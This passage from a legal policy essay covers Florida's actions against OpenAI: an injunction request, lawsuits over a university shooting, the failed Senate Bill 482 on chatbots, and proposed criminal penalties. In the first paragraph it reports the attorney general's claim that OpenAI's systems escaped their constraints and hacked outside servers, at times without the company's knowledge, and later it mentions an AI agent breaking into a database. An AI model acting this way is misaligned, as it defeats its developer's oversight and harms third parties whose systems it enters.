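On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked outside servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He also argued that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

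The request takes the case well beyond misleading advertisements. It raises something like Weil's larger question of whether a developer should be building a system at all. Strict liability would leave that decision to OpenAI and make it pay for any harm, whereas the injunction would let a judge in Highlands County restrict what a San Francisco company could develop before anyone had shown at trial that it broke the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed the motion as the latest event in mid-November, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

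### The Florida State University suits

Private suits over the university shooting may produce a ruling on the same issues sooner. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. A victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

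These cases are harder for plaintiffs than Garcia's was, because the people who died were bystanders and another person's crime came between the chatbot and their deaths. The first problem is manageable, since Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, but the second is more serious. If ChatGPT gave the gunman only ordinary facts, the case resembles Ramakrishnan's example of the programming lessons, where the developer could prevent the crime only by withholding something useful from everyone. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they could show that the conversations gave clear signs of an attack and that OpenAI ignored them.

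### Senate Bill 482

Florida lawmakers tried to set rules for chatbots in advance. According to Martinez's *Mind the Gap*, Governor DeSantis backed Senator Tom Leek's Senate Bill 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights," when it was filed in December 2025. The title is somewhat misleading because the version that passed the Senate, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), lists a dozen rights but states that the list creates no new ones. The bill's substantive provisions come after the list.

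The strictest rules covered companion chatbots, which remember users, ask them unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. Anyone under 18 would need a parent's consent to have an account. Parents could read every conversation, limit the hours of use and receive an alert if the child expressed a wish to harm himself or someone else. The platform would have to take reasonable measures to keep its bots from producing material harmful to minors.

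Other rules applied more widely. Most bots would have to tell users that they were not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least hourly afterward. AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they had removed anything that could identify the user.

The attorney general's office would enforce these rules, with civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. It could give a company 45 days to fix a problem before suing, unless the company had knowingly disregarded a child's age. Private suits were much more limited. A minor could recover up to $10,000, plus legal costs, from a companion chatbot platform that knowingly or recklessly broke the rules for minors. Knowledge or recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, but the bill preserved any other legal claims the family had.

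The bill might have helped Sewell's parents, whose complaint was partly that they did not know what the app was doing. It would have done little for the patient given the wrong dose, who would have gained no new right to sue, or for the victims of an AI agent that breaks into a database. It was mainly about child safety and disclosure, and it left the general question of developer liability to the courts.

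The Florida Senate passed the AI "Bill of Rights" by 35 votes to 2 on March 4, 2026. Senate leaders were concerned that AI systems that imitate human conversation could mislead people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, according to The Capitolist's *Florida Senate passes AI “Bill of Rights” with new chatbot, child-protection rules* (2026). Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith had questioned whether the attorney general was the right person to enforce the bill, according to NewsRadio 92.3's *Florida Senate Advances State AI Bill of Rights* (2026). The House received the bill on March 5 but never voted on it. It died on March 13, as did a similar House bill that had not made it out of a subcommittee, according to the bill history published by the Florida Senate (2026).

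The argument against passing the bill is that AI companies should follow one federal standard rather than different rules in each state, which is similar to Frazier's view. Leek maintained that his bill was consistent with a recent federal executive order on AI. The objection has some force for parental controls, which a company might have to build differently for each state, but less for an hourly notice, which a company could easily show everywhere. There was also no federal standard to follow, because Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law and an executive order cannot by itself override state law. Without the bill, Florida could still use its existing tort and consumer protection laws, as the suit against OpenAI shows.

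### Criminal penalties

In April 2026, Uthmeier also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting, and in September he proposed criminal penalties for AI companies. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while injured people suing in tort need only show that their case is more likely true than not. The state usually has to prove a guilty state of mind as well, so a developer could be careless enough to owe damages without having committed a crime.

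A criminal fine has the same weakness as damages when a firm is too small to pay for the harm it could cause, because the firm cannot pay more than it has. The threat of prison for executives would not depend on the firm's assets, but it could make them more reluctant to look for dangers in their own models.
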